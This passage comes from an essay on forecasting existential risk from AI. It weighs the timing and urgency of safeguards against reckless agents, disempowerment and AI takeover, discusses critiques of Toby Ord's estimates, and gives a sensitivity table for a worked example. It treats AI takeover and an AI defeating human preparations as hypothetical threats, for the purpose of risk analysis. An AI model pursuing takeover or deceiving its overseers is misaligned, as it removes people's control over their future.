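The safeguard against takeover loses no value if it is finished by 2030, whereas the one against reckless agents starts losing value immediately. Work on the takeover safeguard still has to start before 2030, and if the necessary research takes eight years, it is already late for the fast world. Urgency depends on how long a safeguard takes to develop compared with the time available, so the larger, later threat may well be the more urgent one.

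Early work also has a drawback, because nobody knows exactly what the later systems will look like. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord thinks early action has more leverage but is easier to waste, so it should often focus on gaining knowledge and building the capacity to respond. For takeover, that might mean training researchers and developing tests for deception, which would be useful for many kinds of AI.

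Ord also suggests giving priority to risks that are soon, sudden or sharp, where a sharp risk is one that is unlikely to give smaller warnings first. The risk from reckless agents is soon, but the 2026 incidents show that it gives warnings. Takeover comes later and could be both sudden and sharp. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that Ord gives no method for weighing these qualities against probability, so people can emphasise whichever one supports the conclusion they already hold. A dated curve partly solves this for soonness because it shows when the risk arrives. It reflects sharpness only through the forecaster's assumptions about how people respond to warnings.

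### What a single curve can hide

A combined curve looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even this range surprisingly precise for such a subject, and raises the concern that readers will anchor on the published numbers. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice* notes that the total risk could be one in 1,000 instead of one in six, depending on how sceptical one is about estimates of unprecedented events.

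Applying Ord's factor of three to every hazard in the worked example gives a total for 2040 between 17.5% and 77.5%. Anyone publishing a real forecast should therefore show a range and leave out the decimals. The example includes them only so that readers can check the arithmetic.

*A critique of The Precipice* raises the more radical possibility of relying less on probabilities and preparing to survive whatever happens, for example by protecting food supplies and essential knowledge. Such preparations would help after a disaster caused by reckless agents, but they offer less protection against an AI that tries to defeat them. The critique's four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Ord defends numbers because they let other people find his mistakes, which seems right to me, provided he also shows how he got the numbers.

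Another objection is that the threats don't belong on one scale. To draw the curve, a forecaster has to turn hacking skill, political skill and society's reliance on AI into dates. The worked example does this by assuming that in the fast world, adoption speeds up along with capability. If adoption were instead as slow there as in the slow world, disempowerment would become feasible in 2034 in both. Disempowerment's stand-alone probability would fall from 15.5% to 11.3%, a drop of more than a quarter, but the total would fall only from 42.7% to 40.4%, so someone who saw only the total could easily miss the change.

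Showing a separate curve for each threat beside the total makes such changes visible. First-cause curves suit a stacked chart best because they add up to the total. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of treating risks as nearly independent and asking which is biggest. Separate curves could encourage that habit, so the chart should include a note about shared causes.

The total also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows safety standards that define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* argues that existential catastrophes are usually similar enough in severity to compare by probability alone, because in each one humanity loses nearly everything it could have achieved. But it makes an exception for futures full of suffering,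 which could be far worse than extinction. The Notre Dame review suggests that AI is more likely than other existential risks to lead to a permanent dystopia.

In the worked example, the larger problem is that humanity might recover from a catastrophe caused by reckless agents. The forecaster can draw one curve for any catastrophe and another for permanent ones. If humanity always recovered from reckless-agent catastrophes, and they left the other hazards unchanged, the two curves would reach 42.7% and 35.5% by 2040. Neither curve shows the benefits of AI. *Total existential risk* points out that a world with fast progress could have both a higher risk of catastrophe and a better future if it avoids one.

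Finally, a total may hide the assumption that matters most. Ord gives a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* says it is unclear which scenarios he means. The figure might cover only AI that seizes control, or also a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and deliberate misuse. *Democratising Risk* asks researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions. They can go further with a sensitivity test, changing one assumption at a time and recording how the total changes.

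| Assumption (original value) | Lower value | Total by 2040 | Higher value | Total by 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the fast world (50%) | 20% | 33.9% | 80% | 51.4% |
| Hazard from reckless agents (1% a year) | 0.5% | 39.2% | 2% | 49.0% |
| Hazard of disempowerment (2% a year) | 1% | 38.0% | 4% | 51.0% |
| Hazard of takeover (5% a year) | 2.5% | 34.8% | 10% | 54.5% |
| All three hazards | Half | 24.9% | Double | 65.0% |

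Of the three hazards, takeover has the largest effect on the forecast, so better evidence about it would improve the forecast most. An error in the same direction on all three matters even more, and a forecaster who is generally too pessimistic about AI could easily make one.

Changing one assumption at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. If the fast world has an 80% probability and the hazard of takeover is 10% a year, the total is 66.3%, about three points more than adding the two separate effects would give. The table also varies only the inputs. *Dissolving AI Risk* distinguishes uncertainty about a model's numbers from uncertainty about its structure, such as whether the hazards rise and fall together. To test the structure, the forecaster has to build a second model and compare the results.
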